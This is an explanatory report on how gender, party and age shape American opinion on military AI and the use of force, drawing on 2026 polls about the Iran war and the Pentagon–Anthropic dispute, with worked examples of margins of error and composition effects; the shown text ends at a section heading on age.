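# Gender, age and party divides in public opinion on military AI, and what they mean for coalitions favoring restraint

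## What do polls on military AI ask, and what is a demographic gap?

Military AI is any AI system that armed forces use, from software that plans deliveries or sorts satellite images to weapons that choose and attack targets. Pollsters in the United States find that women, young adults and Democrats oppose military uses of AI more than men, older adults and Republicans do. Researchers have studied for decades who supports wars and new weapons, which raises the question of whether opinion on military AI follows the same patterns. The answer matters to people who favor restraint, meaning limits on military AI that range from requiring a human decision before anyone is killed to banning some weapons.

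Polls on military AI are easy to misread because two surveys may cover different things, and a difference between men and women can come from chance or from something other than sex.

### From satellite images to autonomous weapons

Military uses of AI vary in how directly the system takes part in killing and in how much of the decision people leave to it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch chose six uses that cover the combinations of these two dimensions. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate each use was.

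| What the machine does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies analysis for later decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Recommends an action, and a person decides | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggests attack options during a battle |
| Acts without a person | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield |

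The division between lethal and non-lethal uses is rough. Using software to find a supply route counts as non-lethal because the software has no direct part in an attack, even if a commander bombs the route the next day.

The bottom right cell contains autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners call them "killer robots". The human final decision is the rule that a person must approve any use of lethal force. It rules out autonomous weapons but does not affect the other five cells.

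How much a rule requiring human approval achieves depends on the person who approves. Jungherr and colleagues argue that a person formally "in the loop" must also understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, step in when it goes wrong and answer for the result. People who supervise automatic systems tend to lose track of the situation, which makes it harder to step in, and an officer who hurriedly approves a long list of machine-chosen targets still formally satisfies the rule. US air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets. A pollster who asks only whether "a human" should decide leaves respondents to imagine how good that decision would be.

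### Building, using, deciding, limiting

Pollsters ask whether a country should build AI weapons, whether it should use them, whether a person must make the final decision, and who may set the limits. The same people answer these questions very differently. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults conducted on February 25, 2026. In it, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them, but only 21% supported developing and deploying them. And 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Depending on which answer is reported, the survey could be used to claim that Americans support AI weapons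 or that they reject them.

The answers are consistent, since a person can want the army to study a weapon in order to defend against it and never want the army to fire it. But the wording also affected the answers. The 71% agreed with a statement that included a reason, the need to defend against enemies who might use such weapons. "AI-controlled weapons" is also a vague phrase, and some respondents may have pictured a drone with a pilot watching over it.

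The question of who may set the limits differs from the others because it concerns authority more than weapons. Someone may want strict limits and still think an elected government should write them, and someone else may side with a company because they dislike the current government. Answers also depend heavily on the choices offered. In the ITIF survey, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products, even against the government's wishes. When Morning Consult set the company's right to restrict its technology against the military's need for full access, 53% took the company's side. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) added a compromise between company and military as a third choice, and 42% supported letting the company decide. Congress was not among these choices, though several voters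 who picked "something else" wrote that it should make the rules.

### The Pentagon–Anthropic dispute

Pollsters began asking about company limits because of a dispute in early 2026 between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Many of that year's polls mention the dispute, and some call the department by the Trump administration's name for it, the Department of War.

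Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the armed forces used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, 2026, gives the chief executive's reasons. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he called partially autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected to fully autonomous weapons only because current models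 are too unreliable to run them and proper safeguards do not yet exist, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability. So a voter can side with Anthropic without favoring a permanent ban on autonomous weapons, which goes further than Anthropic's position.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to drop its objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". By that account, the dispute was over who had the right to rule out a use. Officials threatened either to bar Anthropic from defense work as a "supply chain risk" or to force it to hand over the technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense.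 Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

Anthropic did not give way. That Friday President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal to take Anthropic's place on classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, and it later had to amend the agreement. On March 5 the Pentagon announced that it had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under federal rules, that label is meant for the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).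 Former defense officials protested its use against an American firm.

Anthropic sued, and because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, the case ran in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company on March 26. On August 27 she struck down the designation before her (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*) and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), and on September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained model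 might shut down in the middle of an operation, and rejected the retaliation claim. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, without waiting for the courts, according to a BBC report reprinted by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) adds that the department missed its August target because Claude was built into several systems, and that it has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

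These dates matter for reading the polls. Morning Consult interviewed people two days before the deadline, when more than half of them had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Change Research interviewed voters from March 8 to 12, after the formal designation and the start of the war with Iran. It also named Hegseth in its question on the dispute, which gave Republicans and Democrats a familiar figure to back or oppose, and their answers split by party.

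### A gap and its margin of error

A demographic gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups giving the same answer. Change Research found that 48% of women and 36% of men would let a company decide how the military may use its AI, a gap of 12 points. Women were also a third more likely than men to give that answer, and newspapers tend to report this larger figure. The size of a gap does not show where the majority lies, which matters to anyone building a coalition. A 12-point gap can separate 36% from 48%, with both groups short of half, or 76% from 88%, with large majorities of both in favor.

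A poll's margin of error shows how far a percentage could stray from the true figure by the luck of who happened to answer. By convention the range covers 95 samples in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,541 voters and *p* at one half, the margin of error is 2.5 points, close to the 2.6 that Change Research gives for its poll. But this margin applies to the whole sample. If half the voters were women, the margin for those 770 or so women is 3.5 points, and the margin for men is the same.

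The gap between women and men has sampling error from both figures, so its margin of error is larger than 3.5 points. It is smaller than 3.5 plus 3.5 because the two errors sometimes point the same way and cancel. The combined margin is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. When two groups each make up half the sample, the margin for the gap is twice the margin the pollster reports for the full sample. The 12-point gap could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to about 17 points, so it is real but its size is uncertain. A 4-point gap in the same poll could easily be due to chance.

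Gaps between smaller groups have larger margins of error. If voters under 30 and voters over 65 each make up a fifth of the sample, or roughly 300 people, the gap between them has a margin of about 8 points. Testing whether women and men differ more among Republicans than among Democrats involves four groups. If each is a quarter of this sample, the difference between the two gaps has a margin of about 10 points. Most single polls are too small to show such a difference reliably.

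This arithmetic does not cover other kinds of error. Morning Consult and Change Research both interviewed people online. If people who take online surveys think differently about technology from people who do not, a larger sample will not correct the difference.

### The composition effect

The composition effect is the part of a gap between two groups that arises because they have different mixes of other traits, such as party affiliation.

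In a hypothetical country, 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want to ban autonomous weapons. Within each party, men and women are equally likely to want a ban, but more women than men are Democrats.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60, of whom 42 want a ban | 40, of whom 16 want a ban | 58 |
| 100 men | 40, of whom 28 want a ban | 60, of whom 24 want a ban | 52 |

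In this example, a pollster would report a 6-point gap between women and men, all of it due to the difference in their party makeup. If women in each party were instead 5 points more favorable to a ban than men in the same party, support among women would rise to 63% and the gap to 11 points. Party makeup would still account for 6 of those points, and the difference between women and men within each party would account for the other 5.

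The usual remedy is to compare Republican women with Republican men, and Democratic women with Democratic men. With larger surveys, researchers use statistical models to hold several traits constant at once, such as age and education. The same idea applies to comparisons between countries. Jungherr and colleagues expected publics to differ over military AI chiefly because each contains a different mix of people, with much the same attitudes leading to support or opposition everywhere.

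But comparing like with like can subtract too much from the gap. People choose their party, unlike their age, and some choose it for its views on war. If a number of women in the invented country became Democrats because they dislike military force, then the 6 points attributed to party in the table came from a difference between women and men.

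## How much do women and men differ over the use of force, and why?

American men have supported military action more often than American women in almost every conflict that pollsters have asked about. Lizotte's *Investigating the Origins of the Gender Gap in Support for War* puts the average gap at around 8 points, with examples including the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War and Iraq. In the research that Feinstein reviews in *The Rise and Decline of “Gender Gaps” in Support for Military Action*, men and women differ more widely and consistently on war and foreign policy than on other political issues. The size of the gap varies considerably from one war to the next, and this variation offers the best clues to its causes.

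### The average gap

The most thorough count of polls is Richard Eichenberg's *Gender Differences in Public Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2003). Eichenberg, a political scientist at Tufts University, collected American polls from 1990 to 2003 about military action the government was considering, threatening or carrying out. There were 486 polls, according to Micah Zenko's newspaper article *Why Women are less Inclined to Start Wars* (2013), and on average 58% of men and 48% of women supported force.

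For *Gender Difference in American Public Opinion on the Use of Military Force* (2014), Eichenberg analyzed 965 survey questions about 24 episodes, from military aid to El Salvador in 1982 to the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria. He found the gender gap across many episodes and types of military action, so it does not come from one unpopular war or one badly worded poll. Its size varied most with the level of violence and with salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Women responded more than men to humanitarian concerns, and in many of the episodes they were also more sensitive to casualties.

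Eichenberg finds that the gender gap is wider for some kinds of military action than for others, but he cannot fully separate the effect of the action from that of the circumstances with these data. Pollsters ask about ground troops in some crises and about air strikes or arms shipments in others, so the enemy, the president and the news change along with the kind of action.

The gap also appears outside the United States. Clements's *Men and Women's Support For War* reports an average gap of 8.5 points in British polls from 1955 to 1966, with 47.1% of men and 38.6% of women approving the possible use of force. In every scenario in a 2011 survey by Chatham House and YouGov, British men were more willing than women to intervene. Zenko reports gaps of 13.5 points among Australians over joining the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 14 points among the French over their country's 2013 intervention in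 Mali.

Eichenberg's statement that the direction of the difference is the same "always and everywhere" is slightly too strong. In *The Gender Gap in Attitudes Toward the Gulf War*, Wilcox, Hewitt and Allsop used a survey taken in a number of world cities shortly before that war began in 1991. Women were less supportive of military action than men in nearly all of the cities, but the researchers found no difference in Lagos and Ankara.

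### Wars for different purposes

Eichenberg concluded in 2003 that the reasons given for a military action and its likely consequences explain why men and women disagree about it. To test the effect of the reasons, researchers have to change them while holding everything else constant, which they can do in an experiment but not with old polls. For *A War of One's Own* (2011), Deborah Jordan Brooks and Benjamin Valentino randomly assigned Americans to read descriptions of hypothetical wars that varied in what was at stake and whether the United Nations had approved the war. Because the assignment was random, differences in the answers had to come from the descriptions.

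The usual gap, with women less willing than men to support force, appeared when the war served strategic or economic interests and lacked UN approval. It shrank when the war had a humanitarian purpose or UN backing, and in some versions women were more willing than men. Surveys that ask only about the first kind of war would therefore make women look more peaceful than men, even though the difference might disappear for the second kind.

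Eichenberg's comparison of more than forty countries, *Gender Difference and the Liberal-Realist Divide* (2016), supports part of this. The gender gap was smaller for interventions by several countries together and largest on questions about violence, force and war. The United States was the only country where men and women differed on whether international institutions are legitimate and useful in general. That disagreement may partly explain American women's warmer response to a UN-approved war. Eichenberg extended the international comparison in a book, *Gender, War, and World Order* (2019).

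The cities survey on the Gulf War suggests that UN approval does not fully close the gap between women and men over the use of force. The Security Council had authorized force, and in most cities men and women differed only modestly in how they interpreted events, how they felt about the main actors and whether they supported the UN's goals. Women were still less supportive of the military action.

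### From Iraq to Iran

Feinstein's study of American opinion from 1986 to 2011 describes a gender gap that grew and then shrank. Eichenberg's data suggest that it shrank partly because men gradually became more sensitive to casualties during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought their opinions closer to women's. But the gap did not close. On The Issues Magazine's *Fighting to Gratify a Sex Instinct* cites polling released around the time of Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, in which 40% of men and 32% of women said those wars had been worth fighting.

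Recent polls on the war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli air strikes at the end of February 2026, have found very different gaps between women and men. Marist Poll (2026) interviewed 1,591 adults from March 2 to 4, and Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters by telephone from March 6 to 8. Hogenboom-Jones's *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* reports a Gallup poll from June, when the United States and Iran were reaching a short-lived peace deal.

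| Opinion on the Iran war | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the military action (Marist Poll, March) | 48% | 41% | 7 |
| Support the military action (Quinnipiac University, March) | 52% | 30% | 22 |
| Approve of the military action (Hogenboom-Jones, June) | 40% | 28% | 12 |
| Support sending ground troops (Quinnipiac University, March) | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| Call the killing of Iran's leaders justified (Quinnipiac University, March) | 62% | 36% | 26 |

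Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between Marist's 7-point gap and Quinnipiac's 22-point gap. Doubling each poll's margin of error, as in the previous section, gives a range of roughly 1 to 13 points for Marist and 14 to 30 for Quinnipiac. The pollsters reached people differently, with most of Marist's respondents answering online or by text message. One pollster also sampled adults and the other registered voters. The men and women in Quinnipiac's poll were far apart on Trump generally, with 48% of the men and 28% of the women approving of his performance as president.

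Gallup's 12-point gap lies between the two and is close to Eichenberg's average of 10 points for 1990 to 2003. The gap has therefore either reopened or never closed. It is about its old size, and only Quinnipiac's figures suggest that it has grown. The Iran war is also unusual because only 34% of Americans approved of it in June, while nearly all the military actions Gallup has asked about since the 1980s had majority approval. Quinnipiac University (2026) found the same 34% approval among voters in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

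The size of the gap also depends on which answer is counted. When asked about the killing of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders, 51% of women and 34% of men called it unjustified, a gap of 17 points. The gap in the share who called it justified was 26 points, because 13% of women and only 4% of men gave no opinion. Some of women's lower support for force is therefore uncertainty, which campaigners should not count as opposition.

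### Why women support force less often

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and each one fits some of these findings and not others.

Perhaps the oldest explanation appeals to biology or upbringing. Zenko describes a late-1990s essay in which the political theorist Francis Fukuyama attributed men's greater readiness for war to aggression and competition for status, which he considered biological. Other writers attribute the difference to how parents raise girls or to the work of caring for children. Barbara Ehrenreich and Katha Pollitt replied to Fukuyama that women have participated fully in collective violence throughout history. Accounts based on biology or upbringing explain well why the gap appears in so many decades and countries.

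A trait fixed by biology cannot explain why the gap disappears when the war has a humanitarian purpose, or why it was absent in Lagos and Ankara. Upbringing and social roles differ between places, so they could explain its absence in those cities, but they fit the Marist figures less well. Among white Americans without a college degree, 54% of women and 53% of men supported the action against Iran. Among white graduates, 33% of women and 43% of men did. If women's traditional roles caused the gap, it should be wider among people whose lives follow those roles more closely, who are probably the non-graduates. Each subgroup contains only a few hundred people, so the 10-point gap among graduates could still be chance. But white male and female graduates also differed by 18 points over Trump's handling of Iran, compared with 3 points among white non-graduates.

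A more specific explanation is that women are more sensitive to casualties. They give more weight to the deaths of soldiers and civilians, so they turn against a war sooner as it becomes bloodier. Eichenberg found this pattern in many episodes, and it fits his finding that the gap depends on the level of violence. It also helps explain why women are more willing to support a war meant to stop a massacre, where force may save more lives than it takes.

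The Iran polls do not fit this explanation if it concerns only American deaths. A ground invasion would put far more American soldiers at risk than air strikes, so the gap between men and women should be wider on an invasion. In Quinnipiac's poll it was narrower, at 10 points compared with 22 for air strikes. Support fell by about half among both sexes, from 52% to 25% among men and from 30% to 15% among women. Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026), from the same March survey that asked about Anthropic, found no gap at all: 72% of women and 72% of men opposed sending ground troops. The widest gap in Quinnipiac's poll was over killing Iranian leaders from the air, which put few Americans at risk. Concern for foreign lives could still explain that gap, though people usually have little sympathy for rulers and commanders.

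A third account points to values. People who believe strongly in equality, including many feminists, may oppose war because they see it as domination by the strong. If more women than men hold such beliefs, a gap follows. In *The Gender Gap in Support for Humanitarian Interventions*, Lizotte used an experiment to test why the gap changes with the purpose of a war, and found that militaristic and humanitarian values mediate the difference. This means that sex is linked to these values and the values to support for war, so the gap shrinks when researchers compare men and women who hold the values equally. An experimenter can randomly assign the war a person reads about but not the person's values, so the link may partly run the other way, with some people describing themselves as humanitarian because they already oppose that war.

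Other polls show differences in priorities of about the same size as the gap on force. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Guns vs. Butter*, 54% of men and 45% of women called keeping American military superiority a very important goal, while 45% of men and 54% of women said the same of combating world hunger. The evidence on education fits this account better than it fits an explanation based on upbringing, because graduates tend to hold more egalitarian views about men and women. But feminism cannot explain the whole gap, because the British gap of 1955 to 1966 and the American gaps of the 1940s and 1950s were about as large as later ones and came before the women's movement of the late 1960s.

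The fourth explanation is that women share men's aims and fears but are more doubtful that force will achieve anything good. The evidence for this is unusually consistent. In the Marist poll, 44% of men and 45% of women called Iran a major threat to American security, yet women were less likely to support attacking it. Quinnipiac and Change Research both asked whether the war would make the United States safer, and in each poll 42% of men and 28% of women said yes. Women surveyed before the Gulf War also fit this explanation, since they accepted the UN's goals but resisted the war. In a 2011 poll that Zenko cites, the share choosing military strength as the best way to ensure peace was 8 points higher among men, and the share choosing good diplomacy was 9 points higher among women.

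It is hard to tell which opinion comes first, because a voter who dislikes a war, or the president who started it, will probably predict that it will go badly. Quinnipiac also asked whether Iran had posed an "imminent military threat" before the attack, and this time there was a gap, with 46% of men and 33% of women saying yes. An imminent threat is a common justification for striking first, so people may have answered partly to show whether they approved of the war. Marist's more general question about threat is less open to this problem, so its lack of a gap is better evidence. Low trust in force also does not explain why women's support rises for humanitarian wars, since force is no more reliable when the cause is good, so values or concern for civilians must also play a part.

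The last possible explanation is party. More American women than men are Democrats, and in the Marist poll 84% of Republicans but only 14% of Democrats supported the Iran war. If the share of Republicans were ten points higher among men than among women, and the share of Democrats ten points lower, that difference alone would produce a 7-point gender gap in support, as large as the one Marist found. By the same calculation, party could explain about 8 points of the 22-point gap in the Quinnipiac poll. This doesn't show whether men and women within each party differ.

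Party explains the longer record much less well. The gap on force existed in the Second World War and Korea, before American women began to lean clearly toward the Democrats around 1980. Zenko points out that it persists whichever party holds the White House, although Democratic women should be readier to support a Democratic president's war. Most likely, women and men already differed modestly in their trust in force before the parties divided by sex, and the size of that difference varies with the purpose of the war. Party now adds to it whenever a war is clearly associated with one president.

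### Hawkish women and dovish men

Neither sex consists mainly of hawks, who readily see military force as legitimate and useful, or of doves, who seldom do. Eichenberg wrote that women are "not uniformly pacifist, nor are men uniformly bellicose", and his averages show how much the two groups overlap. In polls where 58% of men and 48% of women support force, a randomly chosen American man and woman will be on the same side about half the time. In about 30% of such pairs only the man will support force, and in about 20% only the woman will.

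Much of the difference between men and women is in how strongly they support the use of force. In the Marist poll, 22% of both men and women "supported" the action against Iran, but 26% of men and 19% of women "strongly" supported it. Wilcox and colleagues found the same pattern in 1991, when men and women differed mainly in their enthusiasm for the Gulf War.

Scales that combine several questions into one score show a similar overlap between women and men. *Are attitudes toward peace and war the two sides of the same coin?* tests a French version of a scale that measures how favorably people see war. Women scored lower than men in four of the five samples. In the first sample, men averaged 3.27 and women 2.69, with a standard deviation of about one point within each sex. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 27% of those women viewed war more favorably than the average man did. In the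 fourth sample, the averages were nearly identical, at 2.62 and 2.61.

Differences among women can be larger than the difference between women and men. White women without a degree were 21 points more likely than white women with one to support the action against Iran, three times the gap between women and men in the same poll. Eichenberg therefore urged other scholars to study differences among women and among men.

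Because women's and men's views on the use of force overlap, a movement against a war can draw on both. By Marist's figures, women made up about 54% of the Americans who opposed the action against Iran and 47% of those who supported it. By Quinnipiac's figures, which show a gender gap three times as wide, about four in ten opponents were still men.

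## How do party and age divide opinion on the use of force?

The party gap in Americans' approval of the war with Iran is about six times the gap between men and women. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 79% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats approved of the military action, a gap of 71 points, compared with 12 points between men and women. The age gap was 32 points, with 47% of people aged 55 or over approving and 15% of those aged 18 to 34.

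The parties do not always disagree this much about a war. Maxey (2025) notes in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* that 90% of Americans approved of the first air strikes on Afghanistan in October 2001, so few people in either party could have disapproved. A theory of the party gap therefore has to explain why it is very large for some wars and nearly absent for others.

### Party cues

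A party cue is a signal from party leaders to their supporters about which position the party takes. Most people don't have time to study a foreign crisis, so they rely on the judgment of politicians they already trust. The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people first receive a political message, which depends on how closely they follow the news, and then accept or reject it. Well-informed people tend to reject messages that conflict with their loyalties because they recognize which side the messages come from. When a pollster calls, people answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first.

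The theory predicts that if leaders of both parties back a war, the best-informed people in both parties will support it most, because they have heard the same message many times. If the leaders disagree, the best-informed people in the two parties should be furthest apart, and people who ignore politics should differ much less.

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, applied the idea to the Second World War and the Iraq War. He found little evidence for the usual view that citizens weigh a war's costs, above all its casualties, against its benefits, according to a summary on Good Authority, a political science site. In his account, public support for a war breaks down when political leaders disagree about it. He made an exception for attacks on the United States such as Pearl Harbor and September 11, which did move opinion, according to MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof.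 Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*.

The most striking evidence that party loyalty shapes support for war comes from Iraq. The political scientist Gary Jacobson, quoted on Good Authority, reported that Republicans who believed neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks still supported the war more than Democrats who believed both. If people had been weighing the official reasons for the war, the Democrats who accepted those reasons should have supported it more.

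But Iraq also poses a problem for the theory. Few leading Democrats spoke out against the invasion beforehand, and 77 of 100 senators voted to authorize it, yet many Democratic voters opposed it from the start. Berinsky argues that they took their cue from President Bush and distrusted the war because he supported it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, whose work is quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy*, argued instead that some Democrats and independents followed foreign leaders, whose objections American news media reported widely. A third possibility is that these voters simply disliked the idea of invading Iraq. The theory explains less if any opinion can be traced to a cue from somebody.

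A change of president provides a better test, because the party giving the orders changes while the enemy and the weapon stay much the same. In 2013 President Obama, a Democrat, proposed missile strikes on Syria's government for using chemical weapons. Polls by the Washington Post and ABC News found 38% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans in favor. In April 2017 President Trump ordered missile strikes on Syria after another chemical attack, and the same pollsters found 37% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans in favor. Republican support rose by 64 points while Democratic support barely changed. Part of the rise may have come from asking about a limited strike that was already over rather than a proposed one, but that should have raised support among Democrats too. Several Democratic leaders endorsed the 2017 strike, which may have stopped their voters from turning against it.

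Researchers still disagree about why people follow party cues. Some think people adopt a position because it belongs to their side. Others think cues provide information. A voter who knows that a senator usually supports war, for example, learns something when that senator opposes one. *Shot by the Messenger* reports an experiment and a national survey on the Iraq War that support the second view. Statements that hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than statements that helped it, and people who followed their party blindly would have no reason to respond this way. By this reasoning, criticism should hurt a president most when it comes from the president's own party, and praise should help most when it comes from the opposition.

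Maxey reports that support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq fell as casualties rose, and that local pressure led some Republicans in Congress to criticize the Iraq War when their districts had lost many soldiers. In those cases, the deaths changed what leaders said about the war, which gave their supporters a different cue. The effects of deaths and cues on opinion are therefore hard to separate, and Berinsky's contrast between them is probably too sharp.

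Democrats and Republicans moved further apart as the Iran war began. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about overthrowing Iran's government just before the air strikes and again as they began. Net support (the share in favor minus the share against) fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats and rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans. The question's wording changed slightly between the two polls, which could account for small shifts but can't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

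Democrats' support for using force against Iran largely disappeared once the question was no longer hypothetical and a Republican president was running the war. Maxey notes that in surveys going back to 2006, more than 60% of Americans favored using force to stop Iran's nuclear program. Republicans make up far less than 60% of the country, so many Democrats must have agreed. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) suggests that some of that agreement remained. In May 2026, 58% of Democrats said that none of the stated goals justified attacking Iran, while the other 42% accepted at least one goal or were unsure. Yet only 5% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of the war.

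### Cross-pressure between sex and party

Most single polls are too small to compare men and women within each party reliably, so Michael Hansen, Jennifer Clemens and Kathleen Dolan used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey that questions tens of thousands of Americans around each national election. Their article in the journal *Politics & Gender*, published online in 2020, covers the years 2006 to 2016. The survey asked whether people would approve of sending American troops for six purposes:

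- to secure the supply of oil
- to destroy a terrorist camp
- to intervene in a genocide or civil war
- to help spread democracy
- to protect an ally under attack
- to help the United Nations uphold international law

Women were less willing than men to approve the use of force in most of these cases, and the difference appeared in both parties, so party does not explain the whole gender gap. That gap was wider among Democrats than among Republicans, and women were more divided by party than men were.

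Those last two results are a single result. Some invented percentages show why.

| Approve of sending troops (invented figures) | Men | Women | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Democrats | 44% | 30% | 14 |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats | 16 | 24 | |

The gender gap is 8 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, and the party gap is 8 points larger among women than among men. These two differences are always equal, whatever the four percentages are. The percentages alone do not show whether Democratic women are unusually dovish or Republican women are unusually close to the men of their party.

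Hansen and colleagues use the term cross-pressure for the pull on a person whose sex and party point to different opinions. Republican women belong to the more dovish sex but the more hawkish party, and Democratic men to the more hawkish sex but the more dovish party. Republican women respond to both pulls, since they are more dovish than Republican men, but the gap is smaller than the one between Democratic women and men. The gap among Republicans may also be small because some women who dislike military force avoid the party.

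These results suggest that some Republican women could be recruited to cross-party opposition to a weapon or a war, but fewer than one would expect from the gender gap in the whole population.

Polls on the Iran war leave much less room for cross-pressure among Democrats. In Change Research's March survey, 50% of male voters and 33% of female voters supported the military action, but only 3% of Democrats did. If men make up 40% of Democrats, support among Democratic men would be under 8% even if every Democratic supporter were a man. The gender gap among Democrats could therefore be 8 points at most, and was surely smaller. Nearly all of the overall 17-point gap must come from independents, from Republicans, or from the fact that more men than women are Republicans.

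This seems to contradict the 2006–16 pattern, in which Democrats had the wider gender gap, most likely because the questions differed. The election study asked about six general purposes for using force and did not tie them to a president. A Democratic man could therefore approve of protecting an ally without endorsing anyone, but in March 2026 he was judging Trump's war.

### The Iran war and the military budget

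The party gap over the Iran war has stayed wide since the first strikes, although its measured size varies by poll. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026) reports a March Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in July.

| Poll (2026) | Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll, March | Support the military action | 84% | 14% | 70 |
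| Change Research, March | Support the military action | 85% | 3% | 82 |
| Shepard and Daniller, March | Using force was the right decision | 71% | 11% | 60 |
| Institute for Global Affairs, May | Approve of Trump's handling | 73% | 5% | 68 |
| Gallup, June | Approve of the military action | 79% | 8% | 71 |
| YouGov, July | Going to war was the right decision | 63% | 5% | 58 |

Much of this variation comes from how pollsters count party members and which answers they allow. Pew's figures include independents who lean toward a party, and these people are less loyal. 79% of people who call themselves Republicans approved of Trump's handling of the war, compared with 52% of independents who lean Republican. In YouGov's July poll, about a fifth of Republicans called the war neither right nor wrong. The questions also differ. The Institute for Global Affairs points out that some hawks, such as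 former national security adviser John Bolton, favor attacking Iran but dislike how Trump has done it.

Independents have consistently been closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In Gallup's poll, 26% of independents approved of the action, compared with 8% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

The parties divide less neatly over particular actions than over the war. The Institute for Global Affairs found Republicans split on a ground invasion, with 39% in favor and 41% against. Only 4% of Democrats were in favor, so the party gap in support was 35 points, about half the gap on Trump's handling of the war. Strikes on electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians were unacceptable to 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, and acceptable to half of Republicans.

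Rising prices give people a reason to oppose the war that has nothing to do with their leaders. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of people who said local gas prices were going up a lot opposed the war, compared with 30% of those who said prices were not going up. People seem to be weighing the war's costs, which Berinsky doubted they do. But drivers in the same town pay similar prices, and people who already oppose a war may be quicker to notice what it costs them. The poll cannot show how much of the difference comes from prices and how much from existing opinions.

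Democrats are also more likely to say the war affects their vote. In May, 71% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 45% of Republicans told the Institute for Global Affairs that it at least somewhat affected whom they supported in elections.

Republicans and Democrats are similarly divided on military spending. In late July, YouGov (2026) asked about raising the Defense Department's budget from $891 billion in 2026 to $1.14 trillion in 2027. It found that 65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats supported the increase, a 54-point gap, and 55% of all Americans opposed it. Most Democrats (85%) and independents (67%) said the country was spending too much on the Iran war, compared with 28% of Republicans. Men and women differ far less on such questions, if the Chicago Council's 9-point gap on keeping military superiority is a fair guide.

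### Age, from Korea to Gen Z

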